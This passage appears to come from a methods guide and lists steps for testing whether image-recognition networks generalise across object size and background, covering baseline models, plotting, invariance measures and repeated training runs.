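4. Run the aligned, decorrelated and conflict tests at every size. Use decorrelated backgrounds for the held-out categories and pairings.

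5. Run the same tests on a linear readout of the pixels, a readout of an early layer, and an untrained network of the same design.

6. Plot accuracy and the probability of the correct label against the logarithm of size, and mark the level expected from guessing. Plot each category separately as well as the average.

7. Measure invariance in the units that respond, and report how many do not. Train a readout at one size and test it at the others, both with its original threshold and with a new one. Then shift the activity along the directions for size and background to see whether the network's answers change. Small samples can be enough for a first look. In the experiments by Quiroga and colleagues, the normalised variance from 24 images and 24 transformations was within about 11% of the value from 2,304 of each.

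8. Repeat the training with different random starting weights and different choices of held-out pairings. Madan and colleagues trained each network 3 or 10 times, depending on the dataset, and Quiroga and colleagues trained 30 copies to check that their measure was stable. Report the number of runs and show the curve for each one, or at least the range. If five runs reach 91%, 90%, 92%, 68% and 90% at half size, the average of 86% hides the fact that four networks did well and one did not.
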